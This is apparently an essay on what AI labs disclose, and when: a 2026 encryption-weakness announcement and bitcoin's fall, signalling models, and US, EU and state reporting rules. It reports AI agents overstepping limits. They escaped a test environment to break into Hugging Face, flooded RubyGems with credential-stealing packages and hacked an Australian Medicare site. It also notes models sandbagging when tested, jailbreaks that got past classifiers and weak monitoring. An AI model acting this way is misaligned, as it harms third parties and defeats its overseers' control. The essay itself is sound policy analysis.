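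Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it for about a year. In March 2023, it explained that it had first used the model for safety research and was releasing it now that publicly available models were closer to it. This explanation is fairly believable because Anthropic lost out by waiting, as ChatGPT came out in between and won the public's attention.

Google DeepMind's motives seem more commercial. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had become less willing to publish work that made Google's Gemini models look bad. Dye's theory predicts this reluctance, since outsiders can't tell whether a paper was suppressed or never written.

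### Funding rounds, listings and votes

On 11 September 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion. OpenAI released o1 the next day and closed the funding round three weeks later. The launch may well have helped, but OpenAI didn't need it to impress large investors, who can ask for a demonstration of an unreleased model in a private round.

Such coincidences are also common. A lab that makes one important launch a month, at random times, has about a 37% chance of launching something important in the two weeks before any given date. Anthropic released 30 or more products and features in a single month, and at that rate it would nearly always have released something in the previous two weeks.

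A public listing gives a lab more reason to time its launches, because ordinary investors can't ask for a demonstration. US rules restrict promotion before a share offering, but they let a company keep publishing the factual news it regularly gives its customers. A lab that launches models all year can therefore launch one during its offering. There is no public evidence that Anthropic moved a launch to suit its listing.

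Critics have also accused labs of timing their warnings to influence lawmakers. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. A few days later, Republican leaders in the House of Representatives revived a plan to block state AI laws.

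Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, so it had some choice about when to publish. But it also needed time to investigate and warn the victims, and to time the announcement to the revival of the plan, it would have had to foresee that revival. LeCun's accusation was about Anthropic's motives, and he offered no evidence about its choice of date.

### The encryption weaknesses

In late 2026, two labs and the US government had to decide together when to announce something much more sensitive. Most internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest systems, depends on how hard it is to split a huge number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved post-quantum standards.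 Most of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some existing cryptography while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said this had happened "in recent months", and that the labs had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The labs are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the labs knew before the public did, or whether Anthropic made its discovery before it sold shares to the public on 19 November.

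Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, describes influencers who said they had heard that an AI had broken RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA. Because of these rumours, many people were already waiting anxiously when Anthropic published papers on cryptography on 30 November.

The papers were about lattices, and the labs later said the papers were unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to cryptography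 in use.

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA (the US codebreaking agency) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The notice, quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

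The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but a worried reader could easily miss the difference. A mathematician who works on cryptography told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight large technology companies, including both labs, endorsed the government's call the same day.

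That night Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". He advised people to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. In a post he later deleted, he suggested the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, according to *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem* (Sabin, 2026).

Other experts tried to work out what the agencies hadn't disclosed. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use, but didn't say that anyone had broken them. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list of methods that the labs might have found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that doesn't need a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one of these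 curves, P-256, was broken.

Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if an attack took 2¹¹⁰ steps, which is more than 250,000 times faster, even though no computer could finish that attack in any useful time. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

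NIST (2026) said that day that it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that the statement seems to refer to the lattice papers, so readers learned nothing from it about the secret findings. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and said there was no immediate threat.

The labs issued their own statement on Saturday 5 December. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name any algorithm. They also said they would move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

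### Why bitcoin fell

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so someone who could forge them could spend other people's coins. The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging* reported that bitcoin's price fell more than 5.5% in the four and a half hours after the NSA's warning. The table combines later prices from The Rupture Brief, Tangermann and Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026).

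| Time | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 1 December, close | About $59,600 |
| Thursday 3 December | $51,912 |
| Saturday 5 December, just before the labs' statement | About $43,300 |
| Three minutes later | About $44,700 |
| Saturday, mid-afternoon | About $43,200 |
| Monday 7 December | About $46,500 |

The news was probably the main cause of Thursday's fall, because stocks were flat that day and gold rose. But borrowing made the fall worse. According to Causa Markets, more than $2 billion of leveraged positions were liquidated, in forced sales like those of Aschenbrenner's fund.

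The longer decline had other causes. Tangermann says Monday's price was more than 40% below its level in early September, which puts the September price above $77,500. Bitcoin had therefore lost at least $17,900 before the NSA issued its warning, and lost another $13,100 in the six days to Monday. Sabin seems to go too far in linking the whole three-month fall to the panic over encryption, although rumours could explain part of the earlier loss.

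### Was the silence justified?

The labs said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". They have restricted access to the findings and strengthened safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop similar attacks. The case for withholding details is strong, because organisations need years to replace their encryption, and attackers would know where to look if the labs named a weak algorithm.

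But outsiders guessed at the missing details. Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to rush the change, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. He adds that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details had to promise secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Operators of ordinary systems still don't know whether they have a problem. If Valsorda guessed correctly, skilled attackers already know where to look, so the secrecy is doing less good than the labs hoped.

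The labs could have said earlier that their findings did not affect the post-quantum standards. On 2 December, many readers had just heard about Anthropic's lattice papers and could easily have concluded that those standards were unsafe too. The labs published their reassurance three days later. It gave attackers little help, so the labs had no obvious security reason to wait, though the government may have had a say in the timing.

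An earlier statement might not have helped bitcoin much. Its price rose by about 3% when the labs spoke, then lost the whole gain within hours. Investors may have used Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning and concluded that the labs would have said so if bitcoin's signatures were safe. But if the labs had declared algorithms safe one by one, attackers could have identified the weak one by elimination. As in Dye's example, the labs' silence could have had a reason other than bad news.

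### Did anyone trade on the findings?

By 7 December, no evidence had appeared that anyone traded on the findings. This is only weak reassurance, because investigators had less than a week after the warning to find any, and the labs haven't published the dates outsiders would need to look for suspicious trades.

Someone who shorted $1 million of bitcoin at Tuesday's close and bought it back on Saturday afternoon would have made about $275,000, but they would have needed to know roughly when the government would speak. Researchers at the labs may not have known this, but some officials and executives probably did, since eight companies had an endorsement ready the same day.

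The Jerusalem Post also asked whether the warning had led someone to move 17-year-old bitcoins. The owner may have read the public warning rather than had advance knowledge of it. Some of the oldest coins are more exposed than newer ones to an attack on elliptic curves, because their public keys are visible to everyone.

### When should people believe a lab leader?

People outside the labs and governments couldn't check the claim that there was no immediate threat. Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more but wants a slightly different outcome.

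Suppose a lab leader knows how dangerous a new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The public wants precautions that match the danger, while the leader wants them 10 points stronger. If the public believed the leader's exact figures, the leader would add 10 to the true level. The public would learn to subtract 10, the leader would add more, and eventually the public could no longer use the figures to judge the danger.

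The leader can still send a vaguer message. In this example, the most they can credibly say is whether the danger is above or below 30. The public responds to the lower message with precautions of 15, the middle of its range, and to the higher one with 65. A leader who knows that the danger is exactly 30 wants precautions of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so they have no preference between the messages. Leaders who know of less danger prefer the lower message, and those who know of more prefer the higher one, so both kinds of leader tell the truth. If the leader wanted precautions 25 or more points too strong, the public couldn't believe either message.

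Real listeners have a harder problem because they don't know which way a lab leader is biased. A warning that a model is dangerously powerful also advertises it to investors, and any strict rules that follow may hurt smaller rivals more. But the same warning can frighten customers and lead to rules that cost the lab money. Reassurance can be self-serving too, since a lab blamed for a financial panic has a reason to calm people down.

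Anthropic and OpenAI promised to replace their own encryption years earlier than planned, which is expensive and would be strange if they thought the weaknesses were trivial. Outsiders will be able to check some of that work by mid-2027. They can't check the phrase "no immediate threat" in the same way, because "immediate" has no stated time limit.

The two labs' joint statement is more credible than either company's word alone, because they are rivals and each would benefit if the other were caught exaggerating. But both labs have an interest in people believing that AI is powerful. Confirmation from British officials is stronger evidence, though how much stronger depends on whether the officials examined the mathematics or relied on what the Americans told them.

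A lab's claims in a prospectus are more reliable than its chief executive's claims on a podcast, because misleading investors in a prospectus carries a greater risk of lawsuits. But a company can also be sued for omitting a danger, so its lawyers have a reason to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's warning about existential risks in its prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks they are.

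The labs could also have published a hash of their secret findings with the joint statement. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it reveals almost nothing about the document's contents. Once the labs released the findings, anyone could have recomputed the code to confirm that the document hadn't been changed, which would have let people check whether the joint statement had described the findings honestly.

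### How false alarms weaken true ones

A few false alarms can also badly damage a lab leader's credibility. Suppose a listener thinks the leader is equally likely to be careful, with 80% of their warnings sound, or alarmist, with only 20% sound. The listener would at first give a warning a 50% chance of being sound. The table shows how that chance falls with each false alarm.

| False alarms so far | Chance that the leader is careful | Chance that the next warning is sound |
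|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 6% | 24% |
| 3 | 2% | 21% |

If preparing for a danger costs $3 million and prevents a loss of $10 million, it is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 30%. A listener weighing these figures would still respond to a warning after one false alarm, but after two would ignore the next warning even if it was sound.

Sabin sees this pattern in public reactions to AI. In October 2026, people feared that flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, would bring down the internet, but hackers found them much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. She fears that after the encryption panic, fewer people will believe the next warning, even if the danger is as serious as it sounds.

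People often blame the wrong people for a false alarm. In December, the official statements said from the start that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and much of the alarm came from rumours, influencers and one briefed executive. Those who remember only that experts once panicked about AI and encryption may trust all experts less. The labs and the government can reduce this problem by agreeing, before each briefing, on what the people briefed may say.

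A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Engineers spent years fixing computers before 2000, little went wrong when the date arrived, and many people decided that the danger had never been real. If organisations replace the weak encryption in time, attackers may never exploit it. People can then judge the warning only if the labs publish what they found.

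## What do governments learn about unreleased models, and when?

Governments know much less about unreleased AI models than the companies that build them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an information asymmetry. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in their own tests. They keep much of this to themselves, so policymakers sometimes have to regulate without it.

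For example, researchers have found that filtering a model's training data can keep it from learning about biological threats, but officials who don't know what a lab filtered out can't tell whether it took this precaution. They can't find out by building a similar model, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing the public models also has limits, because the leading labs use more capable ones internally, as Bengio and colleagues note.

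Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, they may act too late. The best models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes California's AI law as an attempt to ease this dilemma by making labs produce evidence that later policies can use.

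### The channels

The table is based mainly on a legal summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks.

| Channel | What officials receive | When | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: internal use | Summaries of the lab's own risk assessments | Usually every three months | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
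| California's SB 53: incidents | A short description | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yearly anonymous totals | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours | A redacted audit report | Starts 1 January 2027 |
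| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A detailed report on each model, and incident reports | Before sale in the EU; incidents within 2 to 15 days | At most a summary | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US and UK testing institutes | Access to the model | Often before release | What the institute or lab publishes | Voluntary |
| Private briefings | Whatever the lab decides to share | Whenever the lab chooses | Usually nothing | Voluntary |

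### California

SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk that their models will contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. They send summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. An early version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but later amendments removed that requirement, according to a state Assembly analysis. The final law exempts the summaries from public records requests, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley.

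A lab must publish a report on a new model's risks by the time it releases the model, so California officials may learn about the model no sooner than everyone else. They can get earlier notice from the internal-use summaries, which are due every three months, but only if one falls due in time. Suppose a lab begins using a model internally at a random point in that cycle and publishes its test results a month later, roughly as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. The chance that a summary falls due during that month is one in three. Otherwise, the public would hear about the model before the lab had to tell the state.

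A summary may also contain little information about the model. According to a set of proposed amendments to SB 53, which appears alongside Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, labs only have to summarise the assessments they choose to carry out. A lab can therefore reduce what it has to tell the state by assessing its models less.

The rules on incidents have a similar weakness. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 require physical harm or, in one case, at least $1 billion of damage. If a foreign government stole an unreleased model, the lab would often not have to report it unless somebody was hurt. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, which the lab itself has to judge.

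The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Most of these duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one fine would be less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any of these companies. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymized accounts of reported incidents in January 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis.

California may soon strengthen SB 53. OpenAI asked the state to do so in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider incident reporting and auditors based inside labs. The recommendations were due on 16 November but were not yet public the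 next day, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

The federal government could also weaken the law. The accounting firm KPMG warns that state AI laws may face challenges under a presidential order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override such laws for three years.

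### New York and Illinois

New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Labs will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York uses a "reasonable belief" standard, so a lab shouldn't be able to wait until it is certain an incident has occurred. New York will also receive confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from labs' internal use of their models.

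From 2028, Illinois will require large labs to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. METR points out that the auditor will check whether a lab followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. A lab could therefore pass the audit by carefully following a weak plan.

### The European Union

European officials should hear about new models earliest. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which the developer can know before training ends. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, must also send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report before they sell the model in the EU. The report covers the model's design, capabilities and risks, and explains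 why the developer considers those risks acceptable. The developer must publish a summary only if that would help people assess or reduce the risks.

The EU AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that a lab uses only internally.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed this problem. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was "not intended for public release", but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, also took part. The Institute for Law & AI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI then had to report on the internal model too. If only the internal model had been involved, the duty to report would have been much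 less certain.

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but it didn't report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of free software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The Act defines a serious incident in terms of harms such as death, disrupted infrastructure and damage to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. A lab can therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a break-in that damages nothing physical.

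### Testing institutes and private briefings

Officials can learn more by testing a model than by reading a lab's description of it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

Charnock and colleagues describe a case where this worked well. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes unpublished versions of their classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects). The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

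These agreements were voluntary and didn't let either institute block a release. Testers may also have little time. The EU's Code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release, but a lab that wants to launch before a rival has a reason to allow less.

When a lab briefs a government privately, the lab chooses the subject, the audience and the date. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography before they told the public. OpenAI has published a framework for voluntarily sharing information about incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could change its mind for competitive reasons.

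Employees can sometimes tell officials what a lab has left out. SB 53 bars labs from retaliating against California staff who give the authorities reasonable evidence that their employer has broken the law, for instance by making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly analysis, a late amendment removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, although contractors may also see useful evidence.

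### What the reports leave out

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code says exactly what labs must disclose about the models they use internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four questions:

- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the lab's training process does a human expert review, and how?
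- What worrying behaviour does the lab look for, and what will it do if it finds any?

Labs would update their answers at least every 90 days, and sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers without access to the models. They think labs have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold them to what they wrote. That should discourage false statements, but it gives labs little reason to look for problems they would rather not find. The proposed amendments to SB 53 would address this more directly by requiring labs to report quarterly on a fixed list of risks and disclose near misses, and by letting the state demand records and testimony.

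### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes figures on health spending. The agent had first failed to get unpublished data from a different agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the website. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

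Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs how the Australian government learned of the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the country's parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

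Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He said the breach happened on 18 July, but according to the documents released later, it happened a month earlier.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 |
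| From the record to the email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 5 |
| Total | 97 |

More than half of the delay may have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach. A reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened that part, which is a good argument for the Institute for Law & AI's proposal to require labs to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

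A 72-hour deadline, starting when OpenAI recorded the breach, would have required it to email Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Australia had no such law, and its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report to the state, since nobody was hurt. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office.

The delay also left the website exposed. OpenAI knew for at least four weeks how to make a government server carry out instructions without a password, while the people who ran the server did not. Another attacker could have found the same weakness during that time.

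Australian officials were slow too. Some of them worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They weren't confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, twelve days after its email.

### What METR learned from unpublished examples

An October 2026 review by METR compares what the public can learn about a lab's safety with what the lab can show an outsider in private. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

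METR had also seen examples that the public version left out, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who relied on the public evidence would have been too confident in the monitoring. SB 53 wouldn't necessarily correct this, because it requires only summaries of the lab's assessments.

Ronald Dye's theory of silence would predict this, since a lab has more reason to hold back unflattering facts than flattering ones. But Anthropic may have had a better reason to withhold the examples, because an example of a monitor missing something shows attackers, and perhaps future models, how to avoid the monitor. Anthropic did let METR see the examples and say publicly that they had changed METR's view. The review covers only one company, so it can't show how often unpublished evidence is worse than published evidence.

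Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models.

### Assessors inside the labs

Some evaluators now work inside the labs for longer periods. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

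OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular area of work. These organizations can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't turn its examiners away, and they report to a regulator that can order changes, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and METR can't order changes. METR's staff may still be more useful to the public in one way, because METR can publish most of what it finds, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

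The limits on publication could still matter a great deal. Even a narrow redaction can remove the one example that would change a reader's mind. METR can reduce this problem by saying when unpublished evidence affected its conclusion, as it did in its October review. Delays are harder to work around. If an assessor found a serious flaw a month before a launch and agreed to wait two months, customers would use the model for a month before hearing about the flaw.

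Governments don't automatically get these assessors' findings. Newsom has requested recommendations on embedded auditors, and California could respond with a law that guarantees the auditors' access and requires them to report to the state.

### How much should stay confidential?

Labs have good reasons not to publish everything they know about an unreleased model. A description of how a lab monitors its agents could help somebody evade the monitoring. Rivals who heard about a large training run might also speed up their own work.

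Early test results can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, and that in experiments some have deliberately underperformed. Some tests let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, so it appears more capable than it is. If officials raised the alarm over one early score and the finished model turned out to be harmless, the public would be less likely to believe their next warning.

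Security and trade secrets are stronger reasons to withhold information from the public than from a regulator that can protect it. If early results are unreliable, the lab can say so when it reports them. A regulator that sees scores from several stages of training can also learn which early results tend to match later ones.

Confidentiality can make labs more honest. Labs that had to publish every problem they found would have a reason not to look very hard. Charnock and colleagues suggest that private reviews make labs less averse to scrutiny. But if nobody outside the lab and the regulator sees the reports, voters can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job.

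Late information can be nearly useless when models improve quickly. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every two months, as in one of the earlier examples, it would nearly triple between one quarterly report and the next. Officials who had just finished planning around the last report would already be far behind. A short confidential notice when a lab first uses a much more capable model would probably help them more than a thorough account two months later. The proposed amendments to SB 53 include something similar, a 24-hour update whenever a risk rises well above the level last reported.

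### Each briefing creates new insiders

Anyone who learns a lab's secrets in a briefing becomes an insider. By 19 September, staff at Services Australia, the prime minister's office and several cybersecurity bodies knew about the Medicare breach, five days before the public did. Other governments can share the reports they receive more widely. California may share incident reports with the governor, legislators, other state agencies and the federal government, and the EU may pass some of its information to US regulators. The Institute for Law & AI also wants California to send confidential alerts to other AI developers exposed to the same weakness. Those developers could then fix it more easily, but they would also learn about a rival's problems before the public did.

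If each person who is briefed has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the secret or trading on it, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 5% with 50 people and about 39% with 500. These numbers are illustrative, and most of what officials read would be hard to trade on. But a report that an unreleased model was far better at hacking than any public one could be valuable to someone who remembered that software shares fell after Anthropic announced Mythos.

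Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' reports, and another has joined Anthropic. One of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and governments need people who understand the technology. But a small group of experts writes about these rules, enforces them and works for the companies that have to follow them, so confidential information could easily move with them between employers.

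Telling twenty officials about an unreleased model adds very little to the risk of a leak that a lab already accepts when thousands of its employees use the model every day. The added risk is much greater when only a few researchers know about the model.

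## Does knowing first help labs shape the rules?

Lawmakers who write rules for models that only a lab has seen often need the lab's help to understand what they are regulating. When an interest group tries to change a decision by supplying facts, political scientists call it informational lobbying. Several times, labs have argued for or against a rule while holding relevant results they had not published. No public record shows that any of those results changed a law.

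### Why listen to a biased expert?

Lawmakers can rationally listen to labs even when they know the labs want something from them. In the earlier cheap-talk example, the public could learn something from a lab leader whose aims were close to its own. Jan Potters and Frans van Winden showed in *Lobbying and Asymmetric Information* (1992) that the cost of lobbying can also make a claim believable.

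Suppose a lab tells a lawmaker that a proposed testing rule would block useful research and catch nothing dangerous. The lawmaker thinks this claim is 30% likely to be true, and would drop the rule if they thought it more than 50% likely. Getting rid of the rule is worth $10 million to the lab if the claim is true and $2 million if it is false. If a serious lobbying campaign costs $3 million, the lab will pay for one only when the claim is true. A lawmaker who sees the campaign can therefore believe the claim without being able to check it.

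If the campaign costs only $1 million, a lab with a false claim may lobby too. In the model's equilibrium, labs with true claims always lobby and labs with false ones do so three times in seven, so half of all campaigns are for true claims. The lawmaker gives in to half of the campaigns, so a lab with a false claim earns back the $1 million it spent, on average. The lawmaker makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, as often as if they ignored the labs.

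Lobbying is probably cheap for frontier labs relative to their value. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, when investors valued the company at $157 billion. Lawmakers could learn very little about OpenAI's honesty from its willingness to spend that much.

In *Information and Influence* (1993), David Austen-Smith modelled a lobbyist who can approach lawmakers while they draft a bill or just before they vote on it. In his model, lobbying during drafting generally affects the outcome, but lobbying before the vote often doesn't. Lawmakers also decide during drafting which models a law will cover, and a lab that knows what it will release next year can see the effect of a definition more clearly than they can.

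Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help lawmakers who already agree with them. A lawmaker's staff might have 100 hours to spend on an AI bill that needs 300. If a lab supplies research and draft text that save 200 hours, the staff can finish the bill, although nobody has changed their mind. Anthropic has offered this kind of help. In October 2026, Politico obtained the company's confidential draft of a federal safety bill, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An allied lawmaker who adopts a lab's draft may unknowingly adopt definitions that reflect the lab's private plans.

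### When rival experts help

Lawmakers can guard against biased advice by consulting experts with opposing interests. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found in *A Model of Expertise* (2001) that a decision-maker gains from consulting two experts with opposite biases, but gains nothing from adding a second expert biased in the same direction as the first. Consulting five labs that all want to keep their training methods secret may therefore be no more useful on that subject than consulting one.

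Labs correct each other when their views differ. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed that labs commit to limits based partly on loss, crossing each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's losses and raised several objections.

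His main evidence came from OpenAI's figures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3. A limit based on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

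A lawmaker who had heard only from OpenAI might have missed this problem. But Kaplan could use these figures only because OpenAI had published them, so rivalry between labs is a better safeguard when the facts are already public.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

Kaplan also wrote in his post that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplications), and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. This matters for several state laws. California, for example, uses 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models.

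President Biden used this threshold in an executive order in October 2023, more than two years before Anthropic released the models in question. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53. The table compares what these two bills count with what the New York and EU rules count.

| Rule | Threshold | How it treats later training and copies |
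|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | A separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a covered model |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the original run |
| New York's RAISE bill, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Also covers models distilled from a covered model at a cost of over $5 million |
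| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Counts work to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data |

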